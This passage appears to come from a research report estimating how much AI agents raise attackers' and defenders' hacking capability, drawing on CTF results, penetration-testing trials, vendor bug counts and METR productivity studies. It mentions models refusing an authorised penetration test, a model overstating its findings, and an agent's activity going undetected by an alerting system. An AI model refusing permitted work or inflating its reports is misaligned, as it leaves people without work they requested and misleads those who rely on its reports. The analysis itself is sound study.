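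The AI side's results therefore lie between A (the AI alone) and T (a person with AI). Hack The Box concludes that "Human-AI hybrid models win", but it doesn't separate the results of closely supervised agents from those of nearly autonomous ones, so its report can't show whether supervision helped.

The AI teams also differed greatly in speed and in the models they used. CAI solved 15 challenges in the first hour, and CAI's makers say 0ca took more than 24 hours to reach the score CAI had after 64 minutes. 0ca had started with a free model to save money and tried OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1 only on the last day, when it solved four more challenges, two of them hard. All these models are now well behind the best available, so the AI teams' maximum of 32 does not indicate how many challenges a current agent would solve.

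### Why the teams' choices matter

Of the 958 active human-only teams, 517 solved no challenges. Some presumably tried one out of curiosity and left. Entering the AI event took more preparation, because an agent had to start the challenge machines and submit flags through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. 0ca had to adapt their software to do this. People who can do that, and who are competing for $50,000 in AI credits, are probably more technical and more determined than the average entrant.

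This alone could produce a large ratio. Suppose AI has no effect, but half of the human-only teams are casual entrants who solve nothing, and the AI side has no such teams. The AI side's solve rate would be twice as high. The 27% and 16% figures cover only teams with at least one solve. That restriction doesn't fix the problem, because along with the casual entrants it removes any serious beginners who solved nothing but would have solved a challenge with AI.

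The bias may go the other way near the top. The best human teams may have entered the human-only event because they enjoyed solving the challenges themselves, which would have lowered the AI side's results. Some human-only teams may also have used AI secretly, and Hack The Box doesn't explain how it checked. *The no-LLM policy* of another contest, LakeCTF, admits that a determined team can cheat and that the organisers rely on trust.

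The result of 36 against 32 is weak evidence too. There were eight times as many human-only teams as AI-assisted ones, so if the two groups had been equally good, the best team would have been human-only about 89% of the time. The comparison also doesn't measure synergy, because that would require results for the same people with and without AI, and for the AI alone.

Hack The Box could measure uplift in a future competition by recruiting teams willing to enter either the human-only or the AI-assisted event and assigning them at random. With about 60 teams in each event, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on a typical very easy challenge if the true effect on such challenges were as large as the gap at NeuroGrid. It could also measure the effect of human supervision by adding a third group whose agents run without human help.

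### Agents in the strongest corporate teams

In May 2026, Hack The Box ran its Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a five-day contest for company teams of up to 30 people. The rules on the event page allowed AI as a "co-pilot" but put autonomous and semi-autonomous solving out of scope. Even so, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 designated agent accounts in 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25.

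Of the top 25 teams, 17 (68%) had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75 (21%). The other 21 teams with agents finished outside the top 100. If about 1,000 teams took part, as the event page suggests, they made up only about 2% of the teams below the top 100.

The same pattern would appear if agents added nothing and the strongest teams were the most eager to try them, so it doesn't show that agents put teams at the top. A company with 30 security specialists is more likely than one with three to have someone who can set up an agent, and would probably finish higher even without one. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the teams with agents were mostly those that least needed help, and Hack The Box also says that the association doesn't prove causation.

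The count is also a poor measure of AI use. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so some of the 17 teams may have registered an agent and never used it. A person could also get an answer from a chatbot and submit the flag through an ordinary account. Agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, but AI could have helped find a much larger share.

Agents probably did help some of these teams. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a competitor whose international team regularly finished in the top ten, describes how a team can start an agent on every challenge, let the agents run for an hour, and then assign its members to the challenges that are still unsolved. This gives a strong team more time for the hard challenges, but a weak team may be unable to solve the ones that remain.

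Comparing results with earlier years doesn't establish how much agents contributed. Two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, and the jump in 2026 is consistent with the improvement in agents since 2025. But the median solve came 586 minutes earlier in 2025 than in 2024, and only another 151 minutes earlier in 2026, so most of the gain in speed came before the recent agents were available. The challenges and entrants also changed from year to year, and Hack The Box says it can't isolate a cause.

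Hack The Box could learn more by checking where the 17 teams finished in 2025, before they had agents. If most were already near the top, AI would not be needed to explain their positions in 2026. The case for an effect of AI would be much stronger if many had climbed from the middle of the table and similar teams without agents had not.

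## Security professionals working with frontier models

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. In 2025, ten testers attacked the live computer science network of a large research university, and researchers ran AI agents on the same network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person came first and an agent came second. No group of testers worked with the agent, so the study doesn't measure how much AI adds to what professionals can do.

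### Ten testers and ARTEMIS on a live network

The network had about 8,000 machines. Each of the ten testers received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions, and four days of access to do up to ten hours of active work. Four of them had previously found critical vulnerabilities in software with at least 500,000 users.

The researchers built the agent, ARTEMIS, for the study. A supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at once in these runs, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used five different models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

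Every valid vulnerability earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for difficulty:

- if exploited: detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty
- if only verified: detection difficulty − 0.2 × exploitation difficulty

A critical vulnerability rated 2 for difficulty of detection and 5 for difficulty of exploitation was therefore worth 15 points if exploited and 9 if only confirmed to exist. The table shows eight of the 15 ranked results.

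| Rank | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best tester | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best tester | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third-best tester | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring tester | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

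Second place was close. The tester in fourth had the highest severity score but had exploited few of the vulnerabilities. The paper also lists one more critical vulnerability for this person than their score reflects. The missing 8 points would have put them third, 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, so another run could have changed the order. The winner had done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving the study's machine.

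The ten testers submitted 71 reports, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one type of error, ARTEMIS treated a web server's "200 OK" reply as proof that a default password had worked, when the server had just sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

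The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional. They contrast that $60 with the $18 an hour for another version, which came seventh and had almost half its reports invalid. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the time of the researcher who watched the agent throughout, or of whoever has to check its reports.

The study also shows that CTF scores can be a poor predictor of results on a real network. On Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, an older scaffold. On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 beat half of the testers, while CyAgent with the same model came last. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task, though the same models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS.

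The testers' scores give H and the agents' scores give A, as defined earlier. Even H is a little uncertain, because the testers' instructions neither offered nor banned AI tools. For the lowest-scoring tester, A − H was about 70 points, so submitting the better agent's findings would have nearly quadrupled their score. For the winner, A − H was −16 points, so any uplift would have had to come from the winner and the agent finding more together than either did alone.

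A tester working with ARTEMIS might have found more than either did alone, because they found different things. Six of the nine valid findings from the better version of ARTEMIS were not on the winning tester's list. Eight of the ten testers took over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page, which ARTEMIS handled badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose encryption was so outdated that the testers' browsers refused to open its page. ARTEMIS worked from the command line and ignored the warning, while the testers gave up. But a tester using ARTEMIS would have spent some of their ten hours checking its reports.

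Some evidence suggests that direction from a person would help the agent. Lin and colleagues chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and the GPT-5 version had missed, and gave it hints at five levels of detail. It found three with the fullest hints and each of the four at least once. They conclude that it struggled more to recognise a vulnerability than to exploit one. However, it had only one attempt per level, and more detail did not always help. The agent found the remote-control page when told only which host to examine, but missed it with the fullest hint. The hints also came from people who already knew the answer, and a tester on a new network would not know it.

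The defence was weaker than usual because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The testers also had less time than on a typical job, which lasts one to two weeks.

### Bug counts at Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks

ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025. Most of the evidence on professionals using stronger models comes from organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview early, many of them through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities fixed in one Firefox release. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. Mozilla considers Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the best human researchers, but has seen no bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found.

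Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how engineers pointed the model at part of the code, told it that there was a bug there, and asked it to find the bug and build a test case that triggered it. The scaffold could run the test, so it could dismiss suspected bugs that the model couldn't reproduce. The engineers first watched the model work and adjusted the prompts, then ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file. People still had to assess the results and repair the code, and more than 100 contributed to the fixes.

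The search was therefore close to A, while the number of bugs fixed is a version of T for a whole organisation. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, a rise of 14 to 21 times. The difference would be uplift only if the 2025 figure were a fair estimate of what the same people would have achieved without the model. Mozilla's breakdown implies that about 78 of the 423 came from outside reporters or from methods other than its AI pipeline, which is more than twice the old monthly total. People were evidently searching harder in general, and some outside reporters may also have been using AI.

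Mozilla doesn't give a false-positive rate for Mythos Preview, though it says earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false reports to be practical. It also generally doesn't build exploits. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, largely based on how the program crashed, and assumes an attacker could exploit such bugs with enough effort. Taking over a Firefox user's computer would usually require several of them together. The bug count therefore measures help in finding bugs and can't be converted directly into a number of attacks.

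The security company Palo Alto Networks claims in *A New Era of Security* (2026) that analysis assisted by the new models achieved in three weeks what would take penetration testers a year by hand, and had broader coverage. That is about 17 times as fast by calendar time. The company doesn't say how many people each approach involved or how it judged them equivalent. In April, Palo Alto Networks (2026) had said that hundreds of its best security engineers were assessing the models.

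Without those numbers, the claim doesn't show how much labour the models saved. Suppose five testers would have needed the year, and 50 engineers worked for the three weeks. Labour would have fallen by 42%, from five person-years to 2.9, even though calendar time fell by 94%. With 100 engineers, the work would have taken 5.8 person-years, more than the five testers would have needed.

The company's bug count is easier to check. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a scan of more than 130 products that led to 26 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs), covering 75 separate issues. The usual number is under five CVEs a month, so the increase is a little over fivefold. The factor of seven in Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) is based instead on the five to ten vulnerabilities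 the company usually finds a month. A first scan of every product turns up bugs that have accumulated over years, so later scans may find fewer.

On average, about 30% of the models' findings were false, though the rate varied widely with the information researchers supplied. At that rate, 75 real issues would have come with about 32 false ones that staff had to reject. Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, told Axios that the work still needed extensive human expertise and that building the scaffold had taken a tremendous amount of time.

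In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, Klarich argues that attackers won't face the same learning curve because they already know how to exploit software. That would make the user elicitation gap smaller for a skilled attacker than for a company's engineers. But much of the reduction in false positives came from information about the company's own products, and an outsider would have less of it. This is less of an obstacle with open-source software such as Firefox, whose code anyone can read.

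### XBOW's tests on source code and live websites

The work at Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks relied heavily on reading code. XBOW, a start-up that sells automated penetration tests, also tried Mythos Preview against running websites. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, calls the model "extremely powerful" for source-code audits but only "good, but less powerful" at validating exploits, or showing that a suspected flaw can be used in an attack.

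XBOW's main benchmark consists of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. The agent passes only if it exploits the vulnerability within 80 actions. Mythos Preview failed 42% less often than Opus 4.6, and 55% less often when both models had the source code. Ziegler's team then took away one source of information at a time. The model did worse without access to the running site than without the source code, even though every vulnerability in the set was visible in the code. Real sites can be harder still, because some flaws arise from settings or from the way two safe components interact.

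All these benchmark results measure A. XBOW also had ten experts assess the model, some of them interactively, and they were impressed. One said it was closer than anything before it to a tool that could be told to just go and find something. This is an opinion about T. XBOW didn't record how much the experts found with and without the model, and the survey answers from reverse engineers show that experts can overestimate how much AI helps them.

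Ziegler also found the model's judgement uneven. It rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but it sometimes rejected real vulnerabilities because the evidence didn't match its criteria exactly, and it tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. In a test of whether commands were safe to run on a client's website, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. A penetration tester has to avoid damaging the client's website, so a person may need to review the commands. An attacker who doesn't mind damaging the target could skip that review and save more time than the professional does.

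XBOW's results support the view that models need tools and validation, but they don't show that a person has to provide them. Axios presents the results as evidence that the models need a skilled human, and quotes Ziegler's remark that a model is "a brain without a body". In the original post, the body is the equipment for acting on a live site, which XBOW sells.

### How much of the gain came from the models

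Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares these reports with benchmark scores. It combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). The benchmarks measure what AI hacking agents achieve alone. Most test whether a model can exploit a vulnerability, often one the researchers have described to it.

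Epoch AI's result is consistent with XBOW's finding that exploits were the weaker side. Mythos Preview can be much better at exploitation than earlier models, which is Epoch AI's comparison, and still be worse at it than at reading code, which is Ziegler's. The tasks also differ, since several of Epoch AI's benchmarks use browser engines and operating systems, while XBOW sells attacks on live websites.

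Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview greatly improved the search for vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so participants could search on a scale they might not have paid for themselves. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same bugs. XBOW's results make this more plausible. At its expected price, five times that of an Opus model, Mythos Preview wasn't the best value on XBOW's benchmarks, and running another model for longer was sometimes better.

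The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, which the maintainers considered few. That is a false-positive rate of 80%, against about 30% at Palo Alto Networks, but it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview performed worse on curl's code. The same number of false alarms makes up a larger share of the reports when fewer bugs are left to find.

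Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain probably lies more in fewer false reports and better judgements of severity, which save experts' time. Most of the figures needed to estimate that saving are missing. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of the cases Anthropic reported, but that this figure means little without the rate of false alarms before filtering. Axios reports that Cisco told readers of its guidance on using these models that unreviewed output is wrong often enough to be worthless. Cisco got better results by making the models state their claims in a form that could be checked and then check them.

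The companies also have reasons to present the results favourably. The Palo Alto Networks post with the three-week claim announces a commercial service, and the company added Anthropic's newer model to it in August, according to its *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic invited XBOW to test Mythos Preview, and XBOW's post ends by offering a demonstration of its product. These incentives don't make the numbers false. XBOW published several results unfavourable to the model, and the fixes in Firefox are real. But a company that found little would have had less reason to publish.

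One later study has a comparison group. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compares large American technology firms that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. Firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Of these sources, this study comes closest to measuring uplift, though the uplift is to firms' defensive work. The comparison doesn't separate the model's effect from that of the credits and the staff whom firms moved onto the work, and Mosk couldn't assign access at random.

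Mosk also found that outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting bugs, reported about half as many in the code of firms with access. The firms had presumably found some of those bugs first, so the total number of bugs found rose by less than the number the firms found themselves.

### AISI's search of its own cloud systems

A company's published total mixes the work of the model, the tools and the staff. In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described an exercise that separated them a little by trying three methods on one target. Over two weeks, AISI searched a staging copy of its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

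The first method needed the least preparation. Staff pointed a commercial coding agent at the source code and asked for a security review. This produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many described problems that were less serious than labelled or that nobody could exploit. Some flagged deliberate design choices or problems that other parts of the code already handled. Only experienced engineers who knew the platform could identify these reports, so this method ended up taking the most human time.

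In the second method, staff built a test in which an agent tried on its own to reach information on the staging system that a researcher shouldn't see. In the third, a security researcher worked with a coding agent, approving each action and following the best leads by hand. Both methods found the same serious mistake in how the platform isolated its users. An attacker could chain five steps to reach other users' data without the victims doing anything. One model found the route for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system detected none of the autonomous agent's activity, though a more advanced one flagged some of it.

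AISI concludes that the methods with more human investment gave more conclusive results. For the autonomous agent, that investment went into preparing the test, and nobody steered the attack. Both the autonomous agent and the agent steered by a security researcher also had access to a running system, which the source-code review didn't. XBOW found that such access mattered more than having the code, so it may explain much of the difference. The exercise gives A for the autonomous agent and T for the steered one, and the two did equally well on the most serious finding. It therefore doesn't show that the researcher's steering added anything, although the steered agent may well have needed less preparation to reach that result.

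Nobody searched the same system without AI, so H is unknown. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably not have found the five-step route, but this is an informed guess and applies only to a routine review. A skilled tester with two weeks and the same brief might have done better.

### Controlled trials with professionals

There are controlled trials of AI help for professionals in defence, but they test tasks very different from breaking into a network. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps analysts sort emails reported as fraudulent. Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The agent was built for that one repetitive job, and Bono works for Microsoft. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on repairing vulnerable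 code, in which each participant solves two problems by hand and two with a language model.

No one appears to have published a comparable trial of skilled attackers using Mythos-generation models. Aguirre and colleagues designed RAND's trial for attackers below expert level. The experts in Meta's trial and in the reverse-engineering study gained little or nothing overall, but they used much older models. Claims about how much current models help expert attackers therefore rest on reports without control groups.

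Lin and colleagues' results suggest how large a proper trial would need to be. Their testers averaged 61 points, with scores ranging from 25 to 111 and a standard deviation of about 28. A trial with ten testers using an agent and ten working alone would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain were at least 37 points or so, about 60% of the average. To have the same chance of detecting a 20-point gain, it would need about 33 testers in each group, whose fees would total $132,000 at the rate Lin and colleagues paid. The trial would need fewer testers if each worked once with the agent and once without it, but it would also need a second network of similar difficulty, because testers would remember how they got into the first.

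## Why an AI that scores high alone can add little to an expert

Experts who reverse engineered programs with an AI assistant in 2024 and 2025 gained little or nothing, but their assistant was weak by current standards. A strong assistant could also add little, even if it solves every challenge in a test. It may save an expert only a few hours of a week-long attack, or help only with steps that weren't the hard part. Each reason for this holds only under certain conditions, and several may not apply to an agent that works unattended.

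### Work that the expert or a tool already does

An AI adds nothing to an expert's total by solving challenges the expert already solves. If an expert solves 95 of 100 challenges, an AI can add at most five, even if it solves all 100.

The overlap matters less when the AI and the expert fail on different things, as the better ARTEMIS agent and the winning tester did on the university network. But to benefit, the tester would have had to either know which leads to give the agent or run it on everything and check its results.

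Existing tools can also make the AI redundant. An agent working alone earns points for finding an unpatched server, but it adds almost nothing if the expert's vulnerability scanner would have found the same server in minutes. An agent can add more where no existing tool does the job. A scanner that looks for known flaws will usually miss a new mistake in a company's own code, but an agent that reads the code might find it. An agent can also save labour by running the tools and sorting through their output.

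### The hours that the AI leaves untouched

Suppose an attack takes an expert 40 hours, including 8 spent writing exploits. An AI that writes the exploits instantly and perfectly still leaves 32 hours of work, so the attack goes 40/32 = 1.25 times as fast.

More generally, let p be the share of the original time that goes on the step the AI helps with, s the factor by which it speeds up that step, and c the time spent checking its work, as a share of the original total. Then:

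speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s + c)

In the example, p is 0.2. Ignoring time spent on checking, an AI that writes exploits ten times as fast makes the whole attack 1.22 times as fast, and one that writes them instantly makes it 1.25 times as fast. A large improvement on an exploit-writing benchmark could therefore make almost no difference to the whole attack. Computer scientists call this limit, 1/(1 − p), Amdahl's law. The limit is low only when the step is a small part of the work. If exploit writing took 32 of the 40 hours, removing it would make the expert five times as fast.

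Similar gaps appear in programming. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues that found smaller gains from AI tools in finished projects and software releases than in commits, the individual changes that programmers save. In November 2026, METR, which ran the trial of experienced programmers mentioned earlier, published a review of Anthropic's internal research. Staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence and warned that individual gains are not the same as faster progress for the company.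 Progress also depends on computing power, so the two figures would probably differ even if the staff's estimates were accurate.

The limit is looser if people can rearrange their work. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time and all their other work had to grow in step with it, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, code included. So if the new code is comparable to the old, they must have changed the mix of their work, for example by writing programs that hadn't been worth the time before. Under a standard economic model that allows this, eight times the code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with the assumptions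 and conclusion. AI-written code may also simply be longer.

If exploit writing takes a fifth of the time, the same model gives 8^0.2, or about 1.5. A single attack is probably closer to the strict case because each step depends on the one before. An attacker who can't reach the server, for example, gains nothing from having eight exploits. An attacker who can choose targets has more flexibility, and can look for ones where exploit writing is most of the work.

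### The cost of checking

The eight hours saved in the example assume that the expert can use the AI's exploits without checking them. If checking takes three hours, the attack takes 35 hours and the speed-up falls from 1.25 to 40/35, or about 1.14. If checking takes eight hours, there is no gain, and if it takes longer, the expert would have been faster without the AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about companies, where extra time for review and repair must be subtracted from any productivity gain.

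False reports add to an expert's work. If a share f of an AI's findings are false, an expert has to check an average of 1/(1 − f) findings to get one real one. That is about 1.4 checks at the 30% that Palo Alto Networks reported and five at the 80% that curl's maintainers saw. Wrong findings can also take longer to check than right ones, as they did for the reverse engineers who chased buffer overflows that didn't exist. EURECOM describes verification as a "tax" that often cancels out experts' gains.

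Checking a model's work takes little effort when a computer can do it, as at Mozilla, where software tested whether the model's suspected bugs were real. XBOW found Mythos Preview weaker at this kind of validation than at reading code, though good tools can make up for some of that. Checking whether an exploit will crash the target's server or set off an alarm is harder to automate, because the attacker can't exactly copy a network they have never seen. Those checks may matter most to an expert who has one chance at a valuable target.

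### Tasks missing from the test

AISI's short tasks cover only some of the capabilities a real attack needs, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI cautioned in May 2026 that its results didn't show how models would perform against defended company systems, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. An expert who can manage those tasks may still fail in a real attack because defenders notice it.

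Suppose an expert has a 95% chance of getting through the technical steps of an attack and, separately, a 50% chance of avoiding detection. The attack then succeeds 47.5% of the time. An AI that guarantees success at the technical steps raises this to 50%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. An AI that doesn't help with the technical steps but raises the chance of avoiding detection to 75% brings the total to about 71%. A test on undefended machines would give the first AI a perfect score and wouldn't measure the second one's contribution.

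This reason does not hold if an AI that scores high on the tested tasks is also good at the untested ones. The expert then gains more than one would expect from the score.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

In hacking, nobody has measured checking time and missing tasks together for experts using recent models. The closest study in another field is METR's trial of experienced programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 people who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each job.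 Of the 246 jobs, 136 allowed AI and 110 didn't.

When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent. Jobs took them 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers who saw the study's design predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

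Screen recordings show where some of the time went. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. In a 119-minute job, that would be about 15 minutes, not counting time spent writing prompts. They could have avoided the loss by not using the AI, so a slowdown this large probably means they misjudged when it would help. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes.

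In preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone could often write the core code for several of these projects, but they left out documentation, tests or required formatting. They would have earned credit on a benchmark that checked only the core function, but a programmer would still have had to finish the work to the project's standards. By contrast, in an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. A CTF challenge is more like the web server task, because it is self-contained and has an automatic check for the right answer.

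The trial was small, and the programmers reported their own times. Without an adjustment for the difficulty of the jobs, the slowdown would have been 34%. Another likely cause of the slowdown is that the programmers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best. This may not apply to most hacking, because a penetration tester usually starts on a network they have never seen. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains in unfamiliar code. The programmers' situation is closer to that of an attacker who has spent years on one product, such as a particular web browser.

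Other trials don't show a consistent difference in how much AI helps experts and beginners. In one with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI raised productivity by 26% on average, but senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). However, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a study in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers.

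### METR's follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, but the returning group's estimate is far from the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

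METR believes the true savings are probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. It thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

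The 2025 slowdown is therefore no longer a good guide to how current AI affects expert programmers. However, nothing in the second trial contradicts the finding that they misjudged their own speed. That finding is a reason for caution about a separate METR (2026) survey, in which 349 technical workers reported a median speed-up of three times. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

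A trial with expert hackers could have the same recruitment problem. Giving everyone a fixed set of challenges would stop participants from holding back the ones that suit AI, but experts who refuse to work without AI still wouldn't join, and they may gain the most from it.

METR also found that some programmers couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an agent did it. Measuring time per task leaves out much of the benefit of working this way.

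### Ten targets in the time of one

The calculations so far assume that an expert works on one attack with an AI's help. Suppose instead that an agent carries out the attack mostly on its own, and the expert spends only four hours per target setting it up, making a few decisions and checking the result. The expert can then handle ten targets in the 40 hours that one used to take. If the chance of success on each target stays the same, the expert will on average complete ten times as many successful attacks in that time. A study that gave the expert a fixed set of challenges and counted how many they solved would still report no uplift.

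The agent can raise the expert's output without being as good as the expert. If it succeeds *q* times as often as the expert and takes *a* hours of the expert's attention per target, it multiplies the expert's usual number of successes by *q* × 40/*a*, which is the factor shown in the table.

| Attention per target | As successful as the expert | Half as successful | A tenth as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
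| 4 hours | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 hours | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 15 hours | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Checking reduces the gain much more here than in the single attack. Three extra hours of checking per target lowered the speed-up there from 1.25 to 1.14, but here they cut the tenfold gain to 5.7. The bottom row approximates a case where someone has to watch the agent throughout, as a researcher did with ARTEMIS, and the run takes as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy.

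Some evidence suggests that attackers already work this way. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that AI can now carry out much of an intrusion "with humans intervening only at critical decision points", and points to an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. But Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government. Few interventions also don't necessarily mean few hours of work, since an attacker might spend a day preparing for one decision.

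The reply also depends on the attacker wanting ten targets. A ransomware gang might, because it can extort money from almost any company. A spy who needs the files of one ministry gains nothing from breaking into nine other organisations. For attackers between these extremes, the benefit depends on how much the extra targets are worth to them.

METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the work they would have done without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, and under simplifying assumptions it lies between the other two. This result comes from a model in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), in which people divide limited time among tasks to get the most value.

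An expert might divide a 40-hour week equally between a well-defended bank, where an agent is no help, and a small firm, where the agent cuts the expert's time from 20 hours to two. The same work now takes 22 hours, so uplift on old tasks is 40/22, or about 1.8. If the expert still spends 20 hours on the bank and the other 20 on small firms, they can attack ten firms. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 220 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 220/40, or 5.5. The gain in value to the attacker is between 1.8 and 5.5, and is near the low end if the extra firms have little worth stealing. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. A break-in at one of the extra firms may do far more harm than the attacker's profit reflects, so an estimate of uplift in harm should count victims as well as the attacker's gains.

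Speed can also raise the chance of success on a single target, because defenders have less time to respond. Help Net Security warns that companies underestimate the threat if they plan their response for attackers who work at human speed. Counting solved challenges on undefended machines wouldn't measure this gain.

Researchers could measure these gains by giving each expert more targets than they can attack by hand and recording how many they break into and how many hours of attention they spend. They would need to randomise people instead of tasks, because someone supervising six agents can't easily say which hours belong to which target. METR is considering this design for programmers but notes that it has less power to detect an effect.

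### How better agents change the picture

The overlap between an agent's abilities and an expert's matters less once agents solve tasks that experts can't. A test made up of tasks that experts already complete can't detect this change. Existing tools limit the gain however good the agent is, because an agent can't save much time on a step that a scanner finishes in minutes. This limit has less effect on the total gain as agents take over steps that no tool does.

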